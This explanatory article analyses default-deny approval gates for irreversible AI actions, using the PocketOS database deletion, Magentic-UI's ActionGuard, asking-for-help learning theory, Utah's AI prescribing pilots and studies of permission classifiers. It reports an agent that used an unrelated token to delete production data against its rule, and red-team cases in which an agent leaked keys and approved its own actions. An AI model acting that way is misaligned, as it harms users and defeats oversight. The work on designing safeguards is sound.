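# Blocking irreversible AI actions by default, and what the blocked benefits cost

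## What a default-deny gate is and what it can get wrong

A default-deny gate is a rule that keeps an AI system from carrying out certain actions until an approver says yes. Silence, doubt or an expired deadline counts as no. The approver may be one person, a group or another AI system. These gates mostly cover irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with losses comparable to the harm itself, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records or signing a treaty with no exit clause. People adopt the gates because a bad irreversible action leaves no second chance, but the gates also stop good actions, often without anyone noticing.

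### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, the company's founder, Crane, describes an agent built into the coding tool Cursor and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an access token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it could also be used to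 delete production data. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, had no confirmation step and no delay. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledged on Railway's behalf that a deletion sent through the API ran immediately and could not be undone, while the same deletion made from the company's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. People normally used the dashboard, but the agent used the API, so the safeguard did not apply. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and lists typing the volume's name, a text message or an email as options. Typing the name would not have helped much, since an agent that can send a delete command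 can also type a name. A message to a person would have been a gate, as long as the agent could not reach the channel it was sent on.

The agent had a written default-deny rule. Its instructions forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent cited this rule and listed the ways it had broken it. That reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation after the event. Read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion, because a call to a hosting company's API is not a git command. If the rule is read more broadly to include the deletion, the agent went ahead despite it. Either reading supports Crane's conclusion that text in a prompt is only advice and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

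Thirty hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Crane had spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories and confirmation emails, while customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their reservations. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from when he and Crane made contact. Railway keeps separate offsite backups against disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its interface.

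The lost Saturday could not be recovered, but the loss of the database therefore turned out to be reversible. Crane had no way of knowing this for most of that weekend. A gate has to rely on what people know when the action comes up, and here the agent, the customer and at first the host did not know that the loss could be reversed.

### A treaty that its approvers cannot check

The PocketOS deletion would have been easy for a competent approver to judge. An engineer who saw "delete the production volume" beside a routine staging task would have refused immediately. Other proposals contain no such obvious sign that something is wrong.

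In a hypothetical case, several governments ask an AI system how they should divide the resources that future technology will open up, including those beyond Earth. The system proposes a permanent treaty with no exit clause, no procedure for amendment, and enforcement by automated systems that later governments could not switch off. The shares are based on forecasts that run centuries ahead. The officials who must approve the treaty can read every article and still be unable to tell whether the forecasts are sound, or whether two clauses that look harmless would have terrible effects in combination. They also cannot rule out that the treaty is excellent and that rejecting it will lead to a war it would have prevented.

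### From proposal to decision

A gate takes effect when the AI system makes a proposal, which means describing an action before taking it. The PocketOS agent held a working token, so it could act without asking, and it never proposed anything.

The next step is to check whether the rule covers the action. A person or program compares the proposal with a list of categories, and anything outside the list goes ahead immediately. If this step misses an action that should have been covered, even a careful approver never sees it, so drawing up the list is a separate problem.

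A covered action then goes on hold. A real hold leaves the system unable to act, either because it lacks the credential or because the receiving service rejects commands without a second signature. Telling the system to wait is much weaker, as PocketOS found. In the treaty case, a hold means that nobody connects the enforcement systems while the officials are still reading, because they would have little left to decide if the treaty were already running in practice.

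During the review, the approver reads the proposal, asks questions and perhaps commissions other checks. This procedure has a weakness even when approvers are careful, because the description they read usually comes from the system proposing the action. By its own later account, the PocketOS agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If it had asked permission to "delete an unneeded staging volume", a reasonable engineer might have said yes, and the agent would still have deleted the database even though the gate had worked as designed.

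The review can end in an approval, a denial or a timeout, which occurs when the deadline passes without an answer. An approval should release only the action the approver saw, with the same target and settings. Otherwise, the system could get approval for one action and take another. A denial or a timeout stops the action.

The rule also has to specify whether a system may resubmit a denied proposal. Suppose an approver blocks 90% of harmful proposals. If a system may submit a harmful proposal *n* times and each review is independent, the chance that it eventually gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% for ten attempts. Real reviews are not independent, since an approver who remembers the last refusal will probably refuse again. But if the system rewords its request each time or finds a different approver, the reviews become closer to independent.

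### Where the default matters

The opposite arrangement is default-allow, in which the system announces the action and carries it out unless someone objects. Under both rules, the action goes ahead if the approver says yes and is blocked if the approver says no.

Suppose a proposed action is approved with probability *y*, refused with probability *n* and left unanswered with probability *s*, where *y* + *n* + *s* = 1. The action goes ahead with probability *y* under default-deny and *y* + *s* under default-allow, so the difference between the two rules is *s*. If an engineer answers every request within the hour, *s* is close to zero and the choice of default hardly matters. It matters a great deal when there are more requests than reviewers can read, or when nobody understands the requests well enough to answer.

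Speed raises *s* as well. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so no one there could have objected in time, and a right to object would have been useless without a delay. Railway responded by adding one. Deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, and the customer can cancel them until then. This is an objection window, a waiting period after which the action proceeds unless someone steps in, so the default is still to allow the action. Crane had asked for something stricter. A customer who doesn't notice the pending deletion within those two days still loses the volume, which a default-deny gate would have preserved.

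The simple arithmetic leaves out how approvers respond to the default. An official who knows that silence will bring the treaty into force may object just to gain time, but may never open the file if silence would block it.

A default-deny gate handles silence more easily than doubt. Software can automatically treat a missed deadline as a denial, but it cannot detect that an approver who clicked "yes" was unsure, tired, or embarrassed to admit to not following the argument. This is the main danger for the treaty, because its rule that doubt means no works only if officials are willing to act on their doubt. An official facing an impatient government and a persuasive AI system may well sign despite having doubts.

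### Four outcomes, two of them hard to see

A proposal is either harmful or beneficial on balance, and the gate either lets it through or stops it. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | The action goes ahead | The gate stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Wrong approval | Right block |
| **Beneficial action** | Right approval | Wrong block |

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 covered proposals in a year, of which 20 are harmful. The approver blocks 18 of the 20, a catch rate of 90%, and also blocks 98 of the 980 beneficial ones. The company knows about its two wrong approvals in detail, because each has a date, a log entry, a victim and a named approver. It also has a list of the 116 blocked proposals, but nothing in the list shows which 18 were harmful and which 98 were beneficial. To tell them apart, someone would have to work out what would have happened if each action had gone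 ahead. Banks have the same difficulty with loans, because they see which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Visible errors attract more attention than missed benefits. Crane's post about the deletion drew more than 6.8 million views, by Leib's count. If an engineer had never got around to approving a useful database migration, probably nobody would have written a post about it. An approver who is held responsible for disasters but never for missed opportunities has a strong reason to refuse unclear cases, and the company's own records will seem to support those refusals.

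The pattern has exceptions. A wrong block shows up quickly when the person who wanted the action is waiting and complains, or when a competitor takes the same step and prospers. A wrong approval can stay hidden for a long time. If the treaty has a flaw that causes harm slowly, the officials who signed it may die before anyone notices. A wrong refusal of the treaty would be just as hard to recognise, because the war that follows will have many other causes. People can use experience to correct a gate on database deletions fairly well, at least for the harm it lets through, but they could hardly do so for a gate on permanent settlements.

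### Fail-safe defaults

The principle is older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists design principles for secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is credited to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965, and it says that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the designers of any large system will overlook some objects, and that refusing access to those objects is safer than allowing it. In the terms used above, they were choosing the default for *s*. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. It is meant to prevent gaps like the one at Railway, where the dashboard had a grace period but the API did not.

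Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that wrongly refusing access is the easier error to detect. A user who cannot open a file will report it, while access granted by mistake may go unnoticed in normal use. This argument does not carry over so easily to irreversible AI actions, because people notice a destroyed database but often don't notice that a useful action was never taken. The case for default-deny then has to rest on a different asymmetry, which is that a system can usually propose a blocked action again later, but nobody can undo an irreversible one. This holds for most deletions, but it is much less certain for a treaty whose signatories may be at war next year.

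Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* contains a current version of the principle. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on the draft on 14 September 2026. It is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and applies to Microsoft's own MAI models. According to Hennis (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and a model that reaches it may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. This is default-deny in a pure form, because the work stays stopped if nobody answers. A looser clause requires models to surface durable operations before running them, which gives a person the chance to step in but does not by itself require approval.

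The clause most relevant to PocketOS requires an MAI model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Saltzer and Schroeder did not need such a clause, because a requester refused by a file system would not then search the disk for someone else's password. An AI agent can do that, and the PocketOS agent did roughly the same thing when it met an obstacle, looked for a way past it and found a token. A gate works only if the AI system stops when it is refused, or has no other way to carry out the action.

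Hennis notes that Microsoft is not yet using the draft to train its models and plans a revised version toward the end of the year to guide development from 2027. The draft is meant as a north star and does not guarantee how models perform today. The word "meaningfully" in the clause also leaves the model to judge which violations count. An agent that wrongly guesses that a volume belongs to staging will see no violation in deleting it, and so no reason to fail.

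## Choosing which actions to stop, and how often the system must ask

An agent can misjudge its own actions, so the choice of which ones need approval has to rest on something other than its own judgment. The gate's trigger is the test that determines whether a proposed action needs approval. A good trigger is hard to write because irreversibility comes in degrees and every extra action the trigger covers takes up an approver's time.

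### Degrees of irreversibility

Some actions are physically irreversible. Nobody can restore the only copy of a burned letter, or take back a drug that a patient has absorbed. Others are irreversible in practice, because a remedy exists but the people who need it cannot find it or use it in time. The PocketOS deletion was irreversible in this sense for most of a weekend. An action is economically irreversible when undoing it is possible but very expensive. A city can demolish a bridge it has just built, but only by paying about as much as the bridge cost. An action becomes socially irreversible when people rearrange their lives around it. A parliament may keep the legal power to leave a treaty, but that power is of little use once thirty years of trade, borders and defence plans depend on staying in.

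How reversible an action is can also change with time. An email is easy to stop during a 30-second outbox delay, but nearly impossible to stop afterwards. Railway's delayed deletions now work the same way.

A gate must either allow an action or stop it, so it needs a cut-off on this scale. One possible measure is the cost of undoing the action divided by the harm of leaving it alone. A wrong invoice that would do $500 of harm and costs $5 to correct has a ratio of 0.01. A lost booking that would do $200 of harm and costs $150 to reconstruct has a ratio of 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 would send only the booking to an approver. The ratio is not enough by itself, because the same cut-off would also send an approver every permanent deletion of an unneeded scratch file.

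The choice of which actions to stop must also depend on the size of the harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), a catalogue of ways to build AI agents, describes an "Approval Gate" that rates actions on both reversibility and impact. One set of rules forbids the most dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Unlisted actions therefore go to a person, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. Huang and Zhou warn that a coarse rating scale blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is hard to maintain.

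The chance that an action can't be undone and the loss if it can't are both estimates. If a deletion has a 2% chance of being unrecoverable, and an unrecoverable deletion would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000. Many actions that can never be undone cost less than that, yet a trigger that checked only whether an undo button exists would let the deletion through.

### ActionGuard

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft in which an AI agent browses the web, runs code and handles files while a person supervises. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes ActionGuard, the component that determines which actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action in advance as "always", "maybe" or "never" irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe" and scrolling a page is "never". The system carries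 out "never" actions immediately and holds "always" actions until the user approves or refuses them. For "maybe" actions, a language model judges whether the user needs to review the proposed action.

The "maybe" label is unavoidable, because a click can close a pop-up or pay for a flight, but relying on a judge to decide these cases adds a source of error. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 700 are "never", 20 are "always" and 280 are "maybe", and 14 of the 280 really are irreversible. If the judge flags 90% of those 14 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 266, the user receives about 59 requests instead of the 300 they would get without the judge, but one or two irreversible actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. The approver can also make mistakes. If the judge flags 90% of harmful proposals and the approver blocks 90% of the ones they see, together they stop only 81%.

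Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that hostile text which manipulates an agent may also manipulate the judge, a second language model, in the same way. They also argue that some decisions depend on facts missing from the prompt. For example, whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a project depends on how its owner works.

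Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 adversarial scenarios, including phishing pages and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. None of the attacks worked on the default configuration. That configuration also ran the agent in isolated containers with a browser that held no saved logins, so the result does not show how much ActionGuard contributed. When the researchers switched the protections off, they got the agent to send out private keys. They also got it to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions, which made the approve button no better than the typed confirmation that Crane suggested.

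The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Participants wanted to approve payments and outgoing emails, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. Four wanted a third answer besides yes and no. Two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. The group was small and the errands were low-stakes, but the results suggest that people judge a trigger by the worst thing the action could do, and lose patience when it stops them over something they could quickly fix.

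### Too narrow and too broad

A trigger that checks actions one at a time can miss an irreversible result built from reversible steps. Suppose a company keeps three copies of its records. An agent deletes one to save money, which is reversible because two remain. A week later it deletes the second, which is still reversible because the third remains. Then it shortens the retention period on the third copy, a change anyone can undo. A month later the new setting takes effect and the last copy is deleted, although each step was reversible when the agent took it.

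The treaty could come about in the same way. A government connects the AI system's enforcement software to its customs database, then to payments, then to policing, and each connection has an off switch. After ten years no ministry can function without the software, and by the time officials receive the treaty for approval, its terms already apply in practice.

Huang and Zhou recognise that actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous", and they propose external limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as network restrictions and budget caps. A limit on totals would help with the records. For example, an agent might need approval to remove more than 5% of stored data in any month. A check on the resulting state would help more, such as a rule that at least two copies must exist after every step. Both remedies need something that is easy to count, as copies are, but no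 one has a comparable measure of how far a country has come to depend on a system.

Covering more actions leads to the opposite problem, too many requests for approval. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file written, command run or outside service called, and the developer has to switch attention each time. Wang and colleagues compare this with browser security warnings, more than 90% of which users click through without reading. Some users choose "always allow", which removes both the interruptions and the protection. If users keep the approval step and consider each request carefully, the work slows down.

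### How much review a gate needs

Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and each makes a covered proposal after every 40 minutes of work. That comes to 60 proposals an hour. If each review takes 4 minutes, the company needs 240 minutes of reviewing every hour, which would fully occupy four approvers.

In general, let *λ* be the number of proposals per hour, *m* the minutes per review and *c* the number of approvers. The load on the approvers is

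*ρ* = *λm* / 60*c*

When *ρ* is above 1, the queue grows without limit. Three approvers can handle 45 proposals an hour, so in this example the backlog grows by 15 every hour. By the end of an eight-hour day it reaches 120, and a proposal that arrives then will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes. Four approvers bring *ρ* to exactly 1, which is still too high. They sit idle when few proposals arrive and cannot make up that time when many do, so the queue still grows over the long run.

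Waits become long well before that point. Take a single approver, with proposals arriving at random and review times that vary widely (an exponential distribution). If an average of *L* proposals are in the queue or under review, a new one waits for those *L* and then for its own review, so its average time to a decision is *W* = (*L* + 1)*m*. During that time *λW*/60 more proposals arrive, and in a steady state this number must equal *L*. Solving the two equations gives

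*W* = *m* / (1 − *ρ*)

With 4-minute reviews, an answer takes 8 minutes on average when the approver is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 90%, and 6 hours 40 minutes at 99%. The waits are shorter if review times vary less, but they still climb steeply as the approver's busy time approaches 100%. Staffing a gate so that approvers are never idle therefore causes very long delays.

The effect of an overload depends on what the agents do while they wait. If each agent stops until it has an answer, the queue can never hold more than 40 proposals, but the agents sit idle while they wait. Three approvers give at most 45 answers an hour, so each of the 40 agents gets one about every 53 minutes and spends 13 of those minutes waiting. Doubling the number of agents to 80 adds no output, because the approvers still give at most 45 answers an hour. Each agent then waits 67 minutes for every 40 it works.

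If unanswered proposals expire instead, at least 15 of every 60 will lapse, so the probability of silence (*s*) is at least 25%. Most of the lapsed proposals will be good, because most proposals are good and no one has judged these on their merits.

A company in this position can hire more approvers, require approval for fewer actions, or review proposals faster. Faster review is tempting because it costs nothing at first, but if the company grows to 400 agents with the same three approvers, they will have 18 seconds for each proposal.

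### Letting the system decide when to ask

The system would need to ask less often if it asked only about unfamiliar cases and learned from the answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when this can be safe. The paper defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including both a serious medical error and a disaster on a national scale.

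The model runs for *T* steps. At step *t* the system sees a situation *x*ₜ and either chooses an action *y*ₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff *μ*ₜ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all *T* steps is the product of the payoffs, so small risks compound. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

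Most theory about learning by trial and error adds payoffs up instead, and counts a system as successful if its average loss per step shrinks to zero. Such a system may make any number of mistakes so long as they become rarer, which is no comfort if one of them is fatal. Plaut and colleagues require the total shortfall to shrink to zero. They measure it as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the system's:

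*R* = ∏ *μ*ₜ(*x*ₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ *μ*ₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

The system never sees the payoffs, because in real life people observe whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor. Learning is possible because the mentor's answers are assumed to carry over to similar cases. If the mentor chose some action in situation *x*′, then taking that action in situation *x* is worse than what the mentor would choose in *x* by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, for some constant *L*.

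Even with this assumption, the general result is that if a system asks in a share of steps that shrinks to zero as *T* grows, its worst-case shortfall approaches 1. In that case, the system is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid one. The system can avoid this result only if the share of steps in which it asks does not shrink to zero.

The proof builds an environment out of many small sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and *L* = 1, and the system asks 1,000 times. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 steps and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of avoiding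 catastrophe across 450,000 of them is about 13 in a million.

In environments with more of a pattern, both the rate of asking and the shortfall against the mentor can go to zero as *T* grows. This requires the mentor to follow a policy from a known set, and the set to be simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If it is finite, enough answers about some situations begin to settle others. The result also requires either that situations not be too concentrated on a few hand-picked ones, or that the set have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter kind of simplicity that suffices even when an adversary chooses every situation.

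The algorithm that achieves this keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those whose choices differ from the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, to keep learning. Otherwise it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy chooses, but it asks first if the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each mistake. Together they push the total risk towards zero.

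These conditions are hard to meet when building such a gate. The guarantee only makes the system nearly as safe as its mentor, so the mentor has to be very safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no such mentor exists it may be better not to use AI at all. The mentor also has a fixed policy and always answers immediately, which an approver with 120 proposals waiting cannot do. And the mentor demonstrates the right action, while an approver often says only yes or no. With two options, a refusal reveals the right one, but with hundreds, the system learns very little from it.

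The similarity assumption may be the hardest to meet. Two volumes called "staging-2" and "prod-2" differ by only a few letters, but a useful measure of distance has to put them far apart. A system with a poor measure will treat an unfamiliar case as familiar and fail to ask when it should. In the treaty example, officials have no similar permanent settlement to look back on and no mentor with a record of choosing such settlements well.

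Another gap in the 2024 model is that its system only has to avoid catastrophe and gets no credit for doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets each action change which situations can come up later. The system gets no resets. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions that the system cannot tell apart without help, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

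Under some earlier definitions, a system that took the wrong branch could still count as successful if it then did as well as possible from there. The 2025 paper instead runs the mentor and the system separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards, so a wrong branch counts against the system at every later step. It proves that, under assumptions like those of the 2024 paper, the average reward shortfall per step and the rate of asking both go to zero. Intuitively, one irreversible mistake can lose at most the rewards of all the remaining steps, so if the total risk of such a mistake falls towards zero, the average loss per step over *T* steps does too.

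Asking for help therefore seems to keep most of the benefits of autonomy and most of the safety, but the guaranteed decline in asking can be extremely slow. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the new bound on the rate of asking falls roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, a tenfold reduction takes about 10,000 steps with one number and about 10²² with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and a real system might do much better, particularly if it started with a stock of past decisions, as the authors suggest. They also note that the method needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and that their algorithm "is not ready for practical usage".

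### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators have to decide when to relax a gate without theorems that fit their case, and they usually do so by counting successes. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised it to let an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and 10 to 15 minutes later they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The company says it aims to spare people the wait and the cost of seeing a dermatologist.

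According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the gate loosens in three stages:

| Patients | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

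The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Only the first stage is a default-deny gate. From the second stage on, a physician can correct a bad prescription only after it is issued, when the patient may already have used the drug for a week. This is probably tolerable for acne, which the company chose partly because it considers the condition low-risk. The arrangement depends on most mistakes still being reversible when they are found.

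The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the permission to 12 months and to the services in the company's proposal, which can change only if all the parties sign. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement of the company's use of AI.

If none of the first 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 167 at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such event among the first 500 patients, and about 100 events would be expected among the next 100,000. Meeting the agreement target is even weaker evidence of safety, because the target gives every case the same weight. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a condition that makes the standard treatment dangerous, and the system never notices it. The system could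 still agree with physicians 99.95% of the time, and there is a 78% chance that no such patient appears among the first 500. Later, the 10% sample would include about one such prescription for every 20,000 patients, though reported side effects would reveal others.

Utah has already had a dispute about this kind of evidence. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which the company Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctronic puts the system's agreement with physicians' treatment plans at 99%, according to Deseret News (2026). Yet on 20 April the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms that 11 of the board's 14 members signed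 the letter. The incidents reported by then ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to Hooper Lundy. This record is reassuring about ordinary renewals, but it doesn't show how the system would handle a dangerous exception that has not yet come up.

One feature of the Doctronic pilot is consistent with the asking-for-help theorems. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a good record with blood pressure tablets does not reduce the checks required for antidepressants. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes a check of the first 250 patients, followed by a later review of the next 1,000. The difference matters because, in the theorems, a good record justifies trust only in similar cases, however long that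 record is. Counting renewals separately for each drug class roughly applies that limit, which a single count of patients would not do.

Nolla's last stage resembles the algorithm more closely. The monthly sample corresponds to the random questions, and the escalations correspond to the distance check. But the sample comes after the prescription, while the algorithm asks before it acts. The escalations help only if the system or the patient can detect that a case is unusual.

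A poor record on common cases is a good reason to keep the gate closed, because a system that misreads ordinary questionnaires will probably misread strange ones too. A good record is much weaker evidence about rare cases, which may require knowledge that the common ones never tested. A regulator can partly fix this by testing the system on invented rare cases. If the system handled 300 varied, invented patients with the dangerous condition and missed none, its true miss rate on patients like them would probably be below 1%. Establishing that bound from real patients might require hundreds of thousands of records. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and only if the system treats invented patients as it treats real ones. Until a system has passed such tests, it is safer to relax the gate for ordinary cases and keep prior approval for any class of action where a mistake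 would be permanent.

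## What an approver has to be able to tell apart

Prior approval protects people only if the approver refuses harmful proposals more often than good ones. An approver who refuses both equally often prevents some harm, but also blocks the same share of the benefits. How much better an approver needs to be depends on the harms and benefits at stake.

### When a gate beats no gate

Suppose a share *p* of proposals are harmful. A harmful proposal that goes ahead causes a loss *L*, a good one brings a benefit *B*, and a blocked one does neither. Without a gate, the average proposal is worth

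*V* = (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

Now add an approver who passes a good proposal with probability *a* and a harmful one with probability *h*, at a cost of *c* per review. The catch rate is 1 − *h*, and the average proposal is worth

*G* = (1 − *p*)*aB* − *phL* − *c*

The gate is better than no gate when *G* is larger than *V*, which simplifies to

*p*(1 − *h*)*L* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B* + *c*

The left side is the harm the approver prevents. The right side is the benefit lost to wrong blocks plus the cost of reviewing.

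In the earlier example of an agent that makes 1,000 proposals in a year, *p* = 0.02, *h* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.9. If a good action is worth $100 and a review costs $5, the gate saves more than it costs once a harmful action costs more than about $820.

If the loss exceeds about $41,600 in this example, though, the company should forbid this kind of action altogether. The two harmful actions that slip through the gate each year would then cost more than the approved good ones bring in, making *G* negative, while a ban is worth zero in this accounting.

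Doctors face the same three-way choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment, or run an imperfect test and follow its result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews Pauker and Kassirer's method for making this choice. The test is worth running only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, because outside them the result should not change the doctor's decision. The range between the thresholds is wider for a more accurate test. In one set of estimates for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, it ran from 8.2% to 97% for stable patients and from 0.08% to 23% for unstable ones, for whom a missed diagnosis is more dangerous.

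### An approver who cannot tell the difference

If the approver passes good and harmful proposals equally often, then *h* = *a* and the value of the gate becomes

*G* = *aV* − *c*

When *V* is positive, allowing everything is worth *V*, and the gate yields only a fraction of that, minus the cost of the reviews. When *V* is negative, the gate loses money and a ban loses none. The gate therefore never does better than the better of those two policies, and approving the same share of actions at random would work just as well as the approver's decisions.

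Suppose a good permanent treaty is worth 100 and a bad one is worth −100, and officials who can't tell them apart sign 60% of both kinds. If 30% of proposed treaties are bad, signing them all is worth 40 per treaty on average, and the officials' veto reduces this to 24. If 70% are bad, signing them all loses 40 on average, and the veto cuts the loss to 24. The veto helps in the second case, but refusing every treaty would help more, because it would lose nothing if the status quo counts as zero.

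A human veto over proposals that nobody understands is therefore not a safeguard in itself. The officials would do better to decide once whether to accept treaties of this kind from this system. This holds even if they don't know whether *V* is positive or negative, because their best estimate of *V* still favours one of the simple policies, or is zero and favours neither.

An overloaded gate is also partly like an uninformed approver. If a quarter of all proposals expire at random before anyone reads them, *a*, *h* and the gate's value before review costs all fall by a quarter.

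An approver who doesn't understand a proposal can still have *h* smaller than *a*. Someone who knows nothing about engines can avoid bad cars by noticing when a seller refuses an inspection. The approver likewise needs an observable sign that is more common among harmful proposals than among good ones. A yes multiplies the odds that a proposal is harmful by *h*/*a*, so it is reassuring only to the extent that *h* is smaller than *a*.

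An approver can also be good at telling safe proposals from unsafe ones in some cases and unable to do it in others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, a language model that labels each action as acceptable or not, approves actions in the user's place. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it approved 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. That makes *h* about 0.70 and *a* about 0.68, so refusing 30% of the actions at random would have worked about as well. The same classifier does far better on ordinary work, but a good record there is little evidence of good judgement in unclear cases, which is the problem Utah has with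 rare patients.

### Checking parts of a proposal

Officials who can't judge a whole treaty may still be able to check parts of it for things they know they don't want. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on everyday requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them harmful, using one of four approval screens. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

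| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

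The gap between *a* and *h* grew from 37 percentage points to 62, without anyone having to understand how the agent worked. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but the 95% interval for its effect runs from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens.

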